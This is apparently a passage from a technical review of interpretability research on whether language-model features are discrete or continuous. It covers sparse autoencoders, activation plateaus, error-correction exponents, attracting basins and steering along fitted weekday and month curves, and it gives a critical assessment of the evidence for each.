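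These results show that SAEs can split a curve into separate latents, but they can't show that the network's representation is a curve. Each weekday had its own latent, and an SAE would also learn one latent per day if the days were seven tight clusters.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose a way to put the pieces back together. They record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

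$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between two latents. Latents with strong couplings, positive or negative, form a group. Negative couplings count because latents that tile a curve tend not to fire together.

On nine latents from three known manifolds, these couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation were best at separating the latents by manifold. Cosine similarity between dictionary entries, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did poorly. The full procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But mutually exclusive discrete features, such as dog breeds, also have strong negative couplings. A group found this way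 is therefore only a candidate manifold and still needs testing, for example with the separability and mixture indices.

### Nearly discrete latents in a 3D-shape model

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that features are discrete in a setting where one would expect them to be continuous. The paper studies Dora-VAE, a model that compresses 3D objects and rebuilds them. In this study, the model represents each object by 4,096 vectors, each describing the surroundings of one point on the object. The researchers trained an SAE with 512 latents, about 8 of them active at a time, on vectors from 53,000 objects.

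Most latents responded to position. Three numbers are enough to specify a position, but these latents were active in stripes along one axis and silent elsewhere, as though they marked regions. Miao and colleagues then removed latents gradually, replacing each vector $z$ with

$$z' = z - t\,f_j w_j$$

and raising $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Over 848,000 such removals, the reconstruction error typically followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then quickly, then little again. The jump was sharper for latents with larger effects. Parts of an object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere without sliding between the two places. When the researchers replaced one positional latent with another at equal strength, the affected parts moved and kept their shape.

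The stripes are weak evidence for discrete states because latents that tile a continuous position would also be nearly always on or off. Dora-VAE passes positions through a positional encoding, usually a set of waves of different frequencies, which could explain why some latents have several stripes.

The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they measure the response of the model's decoder. But subtracting one tile moves a vector off the curve, possibly into a region not covered in the decoder's training. Training also added random noise to the vectors, which may have made the decoder less sensitive to small changes. In addition, the decoder predicts whether each place is inside or outside the object, so its output is close to yes-or-no. Any of these could produce an S-shaped response curve even if the vectors vary continuously. A more direct test would move one point across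 an object in small steps and check whether its vector jumps.

Miao and colleagues suggest that training favours discrete states because the gradient that shapes a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength. They present this as a framework that still needs testing in other models and on other kinds of data.

### Random networks and different seeds

Easily interpretable latents could also come from the input. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, they asked a language model to describe the latent from examples, then use the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new text were the ones on which the latent was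 active.

In many settings, especially with larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance, however, when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

A random network can preserve a dictionary of directions that is already in its input. Suppose $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their sparse strengths. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same strengths and new directions. Text is made of tokens from a finite set, so an SAE trained on a random transformer may correctly find discrete structure that comes from the text and not from training. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

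In the later layers of trained networks, latents fired on a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still fired on only one or a few. A dictionary of single-token latents is therefore weak evidence about learned geometry. Latents that respond to one meaning across many tokens would be better evidence of learned features, though not necessarily of discrete ones.

The second control is to train two SAEs on the same activation vectors from different random starting points. If the network used one definite list of directions and SAEs recovered it reliably, the two dictionaries should match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the dictionaries differ.

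Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain the mismatch between seeds, because many tilings represent the same curve equally well. On a circle, rotating all the latents together leaves the error unchanged. But this can explain only part of the difference. If two SAEs each tile a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, every latent in one is within 7.5 degrees of a latent in the other. Their cosine is at least 0.99, so most comparisons would count them as a match. With four latents each, the angle can reach 45 degrees and the cosine can fall to 0.71. Discrete features can cause mismatches too, for instance if one SAE learns Smith's colours and shapes separately and another learns their combinations. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a good reason to distrust individual latents, but it doesn't show whether the underlying features are curved.

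### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Some newer methods try to recover a manifold in one piece. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each, and limit the number of blocks that can be active. The ideal objective for these block-sparse featurizers is

$$\min_z\ \frac12\Big\|x - \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda\,\#\{g : z_g \ne 0\},$$

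where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ its $b$ coordinates, which may be negative. Whether a block stays active depends only on the length of $z_g$, so no direction inside it is special. A single block with $b = 2$ reconstructs a circle exactly.

Finding the best set of blocks requires too much computation in general, so Fel and colleagues tested three approximations. On artificial data made by summing curves and surfaces, single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of individual shapes, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. These data followed the method's assumptions, so the comparison shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

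Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector from DINOv3, a vision model, to a fixed accuracy when latents are grouped into blocks of different sizes. Blocks save bits because there are fewer active items to identify. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 separate latents are active takes about 362 bits, while specifying which 8 of 8,192 blocks of four are active takes about 89. Larger blocks need more coordinates, however, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions.

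*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) also measures how many dimensions the blocks use. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any axis, so it equals 3 if a block varies equally along three axes. The average stayed near 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. The paper concludes that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. That seems too strong, because three independent features that often occur together would also have a stable rank of 3 if their variances were equal, and so would four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The block structure favors grouping features that occur together, so a block may well combine simple features that happen to appear in the same images.

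The results for InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are more convincing. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions and found one block that responded to curves at every orientation. Each of the network's curve-detecting neurons and SAE latents covers only a narrow range. As they rotated a synthetic curve, the block's output traced a closed loop, and waves that repeat once, twice and three times per rotation accounted for 89% of its variance. They could vary the orientation continuously, so they observed the intermediate positions directly. The wave that repeats twice per rotation may explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

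Block-sparse featurizers still assume a finite dictionary, made up of flat subspaces of a preset size. A curve that bends through many dimensions may not fit in one block, and Fel and colleagues note that a feature with few intrinsic dimensions can still spread over many directions.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace straight directions with quadratic forms. Each latent multiplies two linear readings of the activation vector:

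$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x).$$

The decoder reconstructs all pairwise products of the coordinates instead of the coordinates. Weighted sums of latents can then describe ellipses, cones and other quadratic surfaces. For example, two latents that compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ add up to 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Researchers can also find and compare these shapes from the autoencoder's weights alone.

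The method assumes that quadratic surfaces are suitable building blocks. It also loses some information about sign because every latent has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so opposite points on a circle centred on the origin get identical values. An off-centre circle avoids this problem, and Dooms and Gauderis show one for the first digits of years in a language model. They also show an off-centre triangle for shades of meaning of the word "new" and two groups that look linear. These few examples show that the method can find different shapes in one model, but not how common each shape is.

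## Perturbation tests of which directions the model responds to

Most sparse autoencoders learn only from activation vectors, so their dictionaries may contain directions that have no effect on later layers. Researchers can test a direction by changing an activation vector along it and recording how much the output changes. The theory behind many of these experiments predicts that a network with more features than dimensions will respond strongly to changes along its feature directions and weakly to changes along most others.

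### Why superposition should require error correction

The toy model of superposition only stores features and reads them back. A deep network also has to compute with them, and each layer passes its interference on to the next. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network could do this when features are either 0 or 1.

A ReLU neuron can compute the logical AND of two such features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1. Using one neuron for every pair of 1,000 features would take about 500,000 neurons. The construction by Hänni and colleagues needs far fewer, because each neuron takes a random group of features as input and becomes active when at least two of them are active. To compute the AND of one pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons that have both features as inputs. Other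 features can activate some of these neurons too, but if few features are active at once, the average is still nearly right.

Small errors can grow over many layers, though. If each layer doubled the errors it received, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers that correct errors. They prove that a network of width $d$ can then emulate a logic circuit roughly $d^{1.5}$ wide, even if the circuit is very deep. For a single feature, error correction could use the function

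$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34),$$

which turns every value below 1/4 into 0 and every value above 3/4 into 1. Noise of 0.1 disappears, but a real signal passes through.

Negative biases, like those in the toy model's pentagon, also suppress some interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker can get around them by slightly activating many interfering features. If 500 features each have strength 0.02 and an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, together they add 0.5 to its readout.

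The theory predicts that a small perturbation in a random direction will have little effect, because it spreads a little noise across many features and the noise stays below each feature's threshold. A perturbation of the same size along a feature direction should have a larger effect, because it is concentrated on one feature.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Whether it does is disputed even for tiny networks, according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026). One test case is a 50-neuron network that must compute 100 sparse ReLU features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that this network, when trained on squared error, mostly exploits a mixing term and does not really compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a loss based on fourth powers, which penalises large errors more heavily, does lead to computation in superposition.

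### Plateaus around real activations

In the basic experiment, researchers turn an activation vector $a$ from an early layer towards a direction $d$ through an angle $\alpha$, without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\;\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}.$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. Researchers put the new vector back into the model, run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation in a late layer moves. Some experiments instead compare the model's next-token predictions before and after the change using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

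In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) perturbed vectors in GPT-2 small, starting from either a real activation or a random vector drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations. When they started from a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees, which moved it by 68% of its own length. This flat region is called an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector, the predictions began to change immediately.

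Measuring the model's response with KL divergence exaggerates the flatness of the plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that KL divergence follows a step-like curve even when the perturbation is made at the end of the model, where no later layer could reduce its effect. For small changes in the token scores, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two tokens are equally likely, raising one token's score by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, while raising it by 1 gives about 0.12. When the study measured distance in the last layer instead, the plateau became a gentle slope followed by a steep rise. The surroundings of real activations were still flatter than those of random vectors, so the plateaus aren't just an artefact of KL divergence.

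### Stable regions and polytopes

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. They replaced the first prompt's activation with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. They call the areas on either side of such a jump stable regions.

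Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper as training progressed, and they were sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction changes twice as fast in the middle as at the ends. This could produce a mild jump in any model that rescales its activations, so the untrained models are a useful control. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2.

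They interpret the regions as semantic because pairs with similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "breathtaking" and "spectacular", gave nearly straight curves. But they plotted each change as a share of the total change for that pair, so a straight curve shows that the rate of change was constant, not that it was small. In their larger sample, pairs with very gradual changes consistently shared the same last token, while pairs with very sharp jumps did not. After only one layer, the vector probably depends mostly on that token, so many stable regions may correspond to particular tokens rather than meanings. When the researchers intervened at layer 7 of a Qwen2 model, the jump was smoother but still clear.

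Stable regions are much larger than the polytopes that earlier research had studied. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in its input space. Together, the boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into polytopes, and the network is exactly linear within each one. Crossing a boundary changes how fast the output responds to the input, but the output doesn't jump. In Qwen2-0.5B, whose smooth gates are roughly comparable to ReLUs, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, although the path between them usually crossed only one border between stable regions. This count is a weak lower bound on the number of sign changes along the path, because it covers one layer and compares only the ends. A network can therefore have an enormous number of polytopes without having a comparable number of discrete states.

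A sharp border shows how later layers respond, but it is weak evidence of where activations lie. Real inputs might never produce the intermediate vectors, or they might produce them often while later layers respond to them all in the same way.

### Activations built from SAE latents

If activations were simply sparse sums of SAE latents, new sums of the same kind should also have plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations for GPT-2 small by keeping the strengths of the latents active in a real activation but replacing the latents themselves. The replacements were random latents, latents that fire about as often as the originals, or latents that fire about as often and also have similar angles to the strongest latent.

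They first used these vectors as targets, moving from a real activation towards each one and recording where the output changed fastest. Some targets are further away than others, so they recorded this point both as a distance from the activation and as a fraction of the distance to the target.

| Target | Distance moved at the steepest point | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
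| Latents matched for frequency and angle | 21.7 | 56% |
| Latents matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 55% |
| Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the distances that the angles between latents matter. The last column weakens this conclusion, because random latents did as well as carefully matched ones once the researchers adjusted for distance to the target. Both columns do show a difference between sums of latents and Gaussian vectors.

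When used as starting points, the synthetic vectors had weaker plateaus than real activations. Vectors matched for frequency and angle had plateaus about as weak as those around Gaussian vectors, and vectors matched only for frequency had even weaker ones. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference from real activations. If the model corrected each feature separately, and the SAE latents were its features, these sums of latents should have had plateaus as clear as those around real activations. At least one of those assumptions seems to be wrong, or the method combined latents that never activate together.

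### Choosing a fair random direction

Whether a direction seems "sensitive" depends heavily on which random directions it is compared with. An isotropic random direction lies mostly in dimensions along which activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 responds weakly to changes there. Directions related to real activations can then seem unusually sensitive just because activations vary more in some directions than in others.

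| Random direction | How to construct it | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw a direction uniformly from the sphere | The covariance of the activations |
| Covariance-matched difference | Subtract the original activation from a matched Gaussian vector | Removal of the original activation |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Subtract one matched Gaussian vector from another | Structure beyond the covariance |
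| Real mixture | Subtract one unrelated real activation from another | Whether the two activations differ in a single feature or in many |

Heimersheim and Mendel compared directions towards other real activations with directions towards matched Gaussian vectors. GPT-2 responded earlier to the directions towards real activations, which seemed to confirm that it is more sensitive to feature directions. But both kinds of direction were computed by subtracting the original activation from the target. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, half of the direction's squared length comes from removing the original activation, which could affect the output whatever the target is.

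In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with mixtures, which do not include the original activation. They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small at about 2 million token positions. Directions that removed the original activation had larger effects than mixtures, and real mixtures had almost the same average effect as Gaussian ones. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result about sensitive directions. However, the similarity between real and Gaussian mixtures is only weak evidence against a dictionary, because two unrelated activations may differ in a couple of hundred features, and a sum of that many can behave much like a Gaussian vector.

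Wes Gurnee had reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output far more than an isotropic change of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim found that the new baseline, a covariance-matched mixture, had nearly the same effect as the reconstruction in layer 6, though the comparison varied between layers. Individual SAE directions always had more effect than isotropic ones, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures. The model was more sensitive to directions from SAEs with fewer active latents.

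### Where plateaus form

In 2025, researchers experimenting on GPT-2 Large traced plateaus to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. When they held the output of these layers constant along a path between two activations, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention layers' output constant made little difference. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also observed that feedforward layers are mainly responsible.

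The plateaus became flatter and their borders sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Sharp borders therefore don't require a sharp threshold in any single layer. If each of 20 layers made the transition 1.2 times as steep, together they would make it about 38 times as steep. In the GPT-2 experiments, neurons also switched on or off somewhat more densely near a plateau's border, which suggests that many small polytope boundaries together form the border of a stable region.

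### Mixtures of two directions

A model can be sensitive to a direction that isn't a feature, for example because activations vary a lot along it. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore ask whether the model is more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures of it with another direction. They use the term "feature-specific error correction" for a mechanism that favours features in this way.

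Their main experiments turn activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measure the change in the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, the procedure is:

1. Take the last-token activations of 30 short text prompts, and make the two directions perpendicular to each activation and to each other.
2. Turn the activations towards each direction alone and record the median change over the 30 prompts at each angle.
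3. Set a threshold at half of the smaller of the two maximum changes. The smallest angle at which the change passes this threshold is the plateau-breaking angle.
4. Repeat this for mixtures $\cos\varphi\,d_1 + \sin\varphi\,d_2$, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees.
5. Fit an exponent $p$ to the resulting angles.

They assume that a perturbation $v$ produces a response

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big),$$

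where the $f_i$ are the directions that matter, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $F$ is some function of the total. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the angle $\alpha$ for a mixture satisfies

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

This describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when $p = 2$ and approaches a rectangle as $p$ grows. Dividing by $\sin\alpha_1$ and $\sin\alpha_2$ makes $p$ independent of which pure direction is more sensitive.

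Suppose both directions break the plateau at 40 degrees. For an equal mixture, $\cos\varphi = \sin\varphi = 1/\sqrt2$, and the equation gives

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin 40^\circ.$$

At $p = 2$, the mixture also breaks the plateau at 40 degrees. At $p = 2.4$, the sine of the angle has to be 1.06 times as large, so the angle is about 43 degrees. As $p$ grows, the factor approaches 1.41, because each direction's threshold becomes independent of the other's.

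A 6% difference is small, but it would grow if a perturbation were spread over more features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only mixtures of two chosen directions, but if the same formula held for an equal mixture of 1,000, the sine would have to be 78% larger at $p = 2.4$. Interference is usually spread over many features, so even a modest exponent could help a network ignore it.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

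When $p = 2$, the sum inside $F$ is a quadratic form:

$$\sum_i w_i (f_i\cdot v)^2 = v^\top A\,v, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top.$$

$A$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues however many features there are, so $d$ perpendicular directions are enough to describe the response. For example, three equally sensitive features can lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, like the triangle in the toy model. Their squared cosines with any direction in the plane add up to 3/2, so the response is the same in every direction in the plane and doesn't reveal where the features are.

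When $p = 2$, even $d$ perpendicular features cannot all stand out. If their sensitivities differ, some mixtures of the most sensitive features have more effect than the least sensitive feature. If the sensitivities are equal, every direction has the same effect.

An exponent above 2 weakens the combined influence of many small overlaps. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 points along one of many equally weighted random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions. The matching feature contributes 1 to the sum. At $p = 2$, about 4,100 other features together contribute the same amount. By a rough calculation, that number rises to about 18,000 at $p = 2.4$ and about 160,000 at $p = 3$. With an exponent above 2, a network can therefore make more than $d$ directions stand out, provided they are spread evenly and are nearly perpendicular. In the crowded triangle, the three features stand out only if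 $p$ is above 4.

### What the exponents show

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted exponents for three kinds of candidate feature and three controls. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for directions with large effects on later layers. The SAE directions are the most active entries of a published dictionary. The controls are principal components (PCA), isotropic random directions and random differences, each of which is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations.

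| Direction type | Mean $p$ | 95% interval for the mean | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The comparison with random differences is the most persuasive evidence because those directions reflect the covariance of real activations and come from the same averaging procedure as contrastive ones, but have no shared concept. The MELBO result is weaker evidence because the method selects directions to which the model is sensitive, so the model could easily be less sensitive to mixtures of them for that reason alone.

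The contrastive result held in five other models from different families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers used other layers, thresholds and measures of change. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They did not repeat the SAE and MELBO tests in the other models.

The method was also tested on a two-layer network whose features are known exactly. The network removes noise from inputs that have 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as it has neurons. Its true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6, so the language models' true features might have higher exponents than the contrastive directions do. These results are good evidence that the measurement works, but not that language models use the same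 mechanism, because the network has random weights, two fitted scale factors and an unusual activation function, tanh cubed.

A high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Attracting basins

Heimersheim co-wrote the experiments on plateaus, stable regions, synthetic activations and exponents, so a study from another group is a useful check. Finlayson and colleagues examined Llama, OLMo and Qwen models by sending whole circles of activation vectors through several layers. A circle through an activation $x$ in the direction of a perpendicular unit vector $u$ is

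$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\big(\cos\theta\;\hat x + \sin\theta\;u\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1. They measured how fast the output moves as $\theta$ changes. Where it moves slowly, the layers push nearby vectors closer together relative to other parts of the circle, and the researchers call such a region an attracting basin.

On circles through two real activations, each activation usually had its own basin, separated by a barrier of fast change. Pairs of Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from Gaussian pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. This difference appeared only after several layers, which fits the evidence that plateaus build up gradually. The difference is also good evidence that the models' response depends on more than the covariance of their activations.

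The synthetic vectors also changed length differently from real activations. In many layers they shrank while the real ones grew moderately, but after more layers their growth approached that of the real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. It may be, but similar growth rates don't prove that a vector has returned to a region where real activations lie.

Basins also seem to matter for steering. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the first token of an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusal made the model refuse. In another experiment, the researchers steered Llama from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the vector landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese predictions to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, where they had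 tuned the fixed strength, the share fell only from 11.2% to 10.6%. They did not compare the method with another rule that adapts to each token, so part of the gain may come from adapting the strength rather than from using basins.

Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory. They expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Activations could vary continuously within each basin even when unrelated activations fall in separate basins.

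### Explanations that need no superposition

The simplest alternative explanation is that training makes a model robust around the activations that usually occur in it. This explains why untrained models lack stable regions and why Gaussian vectors lack strong plateaus. It also explains the weak plateaus around sums of SAE latents better than feature-by-feature correction, because many of those sums may be unlike the model's usual activations. Heimersheim himself warned that the original plateau result might show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

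Tasks with discrete answers can also create flat regions with sharp borders. Such regions formed in Brandon and colleagues' small networks, even though those networks did not need to store more features than dimensions. A language model has to choose between tokens, so its later layers may also sharpen distinctions.

Discrete states could explain why contrastive directions have higher exponents than random differences, which general robustness does not obviously explain. Suppose an activation sits at the centre of one cluster, and the borders with two neighbouring clusters are flat and perpendicular to the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. If each border is at distance $h$, a perturbation along either direction reaches a border after a distance $h$, while an equal mixture of the two reaches one after $1.41h$. This is the limit of very large $p$, even though the model has no dictionary of features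 that it adds together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention a manifold as a possible explanation, since later layers might push vectors that have left the manifold back towards it.

The argument that $p = 2$ cannot support superposition does not imply that $p > 2$ requires it. A network with no more features than dimensions, each feature in its own perpendicular direction, could also have $p > 2$. The experiments used 33 contrastive directions in a model with thousands of dimensions, so they couldn't show that more than $d$ directions stand out. A stronger test would look for more than $d$ directions around the same activation, where the model is more sensitive to each of them than to their mixtures.

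## Testing whether the space between known values is used

A spline is a smooth curve that passes exactly through a given set of points. To study the weekday ring, researchers usually average a model's activation vectors for each day and fit a closed spline through the seven averages. The fitted curve is continuous whatever the model does, because a spline through any seven points is continuous. The order of the averages is informative. Seven points allow 360 closed tours, and Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest tour followed the calendar in every ring they fitted. But a model that uses only the seven points could also have them in calendar order.

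Gupta and colleagues set two conditions for treating the stretches between the days as part of the representation. Real inputs must sometimes produce activation vectors there, and a vector there must make the model behave as it would for an intermediate value. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside a model, tests something weaker. It samples points along such splines and checks whether the model's output at each point is a valid instance of the concept. A model with seven separate states could pass, because it would output a real day at every point on the ring.

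### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to a model's activations control its behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar questions about days, months, letters and ages. They took the activation vectors at the last token in layer 28 of 32, averaged those for questions with the same correct answer, and fitted a spline through the averages in a 64-dimensional subspace.

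They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For the weekday questions, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ is the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\|,$$

where the square root applies to each entry. Since probabilities add up to 1, their square roots form a vector of length 1, so the output curve lies on a sphere.

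The researchers steered the model by replacing the activation vector with each of 50 points between two averages, along either the curve or a straight line. They measured each output's distance from the nearest point on the output curve, using $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, and accumulated these distances over the path.

| Task | Correlation of output distances with distances along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distances | Straying when steering along the curve | Straying when steering in a straight line |
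|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but along a straight line it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also searched for activation vectors whose outputs would follow the output curve. For weekdays, these vectors matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

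The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. Distance along a curve is a running total of steps, and two running totals over the same ordered values almost always correlate strongly. If the steps on two unrelated curves varied independently by 30% around their average, the correlation over ages 10 to 100 would still be about 0.99.

The steering results are convincing evidence that following the curve gives more orderly control than cutting across it. They are much weaker evidence about the space between known values, because the output curve is also a spline. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 100% to Tuesday at one average and 100% to Wednesday at the next. Halfway between them on the sphere, each day has a probability of 50%. Any path that shifts probability directly from Tuesday to Wednesday therefore counts as natural, even if no unaltered question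 would produce that mixture.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues showed that smooth transitions can occur where no intermediate value exists. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5-by-5 grid, with nothing between neighbouring points, and gave the model a long random walk over the grid. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and steering across a fitted surface moved probability smoothly from each word to its neighbour.

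### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier in the network. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the weekday token in layer 2, they changed the activation vector $x$ to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the fitted ring. They then followed the effect to the full stop at the end of the sentence. In arithmetic questions, the seven weekday names take 74% of the probability for the next token, which could force a discrete answer. After these sentences they take only 2%.

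As the researchers moved around the ring in equal steps, the residual stream at layer 28 changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This contrast grew from layer to layer. The output softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can't explain the pattern because it comes after the residual stream. The same pattern in the output probabilities alone would have been weak evidence, because softmax can produce it from scores that change steadily. For example, if the difference between two days' scores rises steadily from −10 to 10, the probability of the second day goes from 10% to 90% within the middle 22% of the path.

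They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 vector with respect to the layer-2 vector. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity over all directions. They computed this norm on a grid of points on, inside and outside the ring, and found seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

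This table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space the days span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

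All the large ratios are along the ring, which is one direction out of thousands. At points between the days, Llama and Mistral seem slightly more sensitive in every direction, as one would expect if those points were unusual for the model. GPT-2 XL shows no sign of this.

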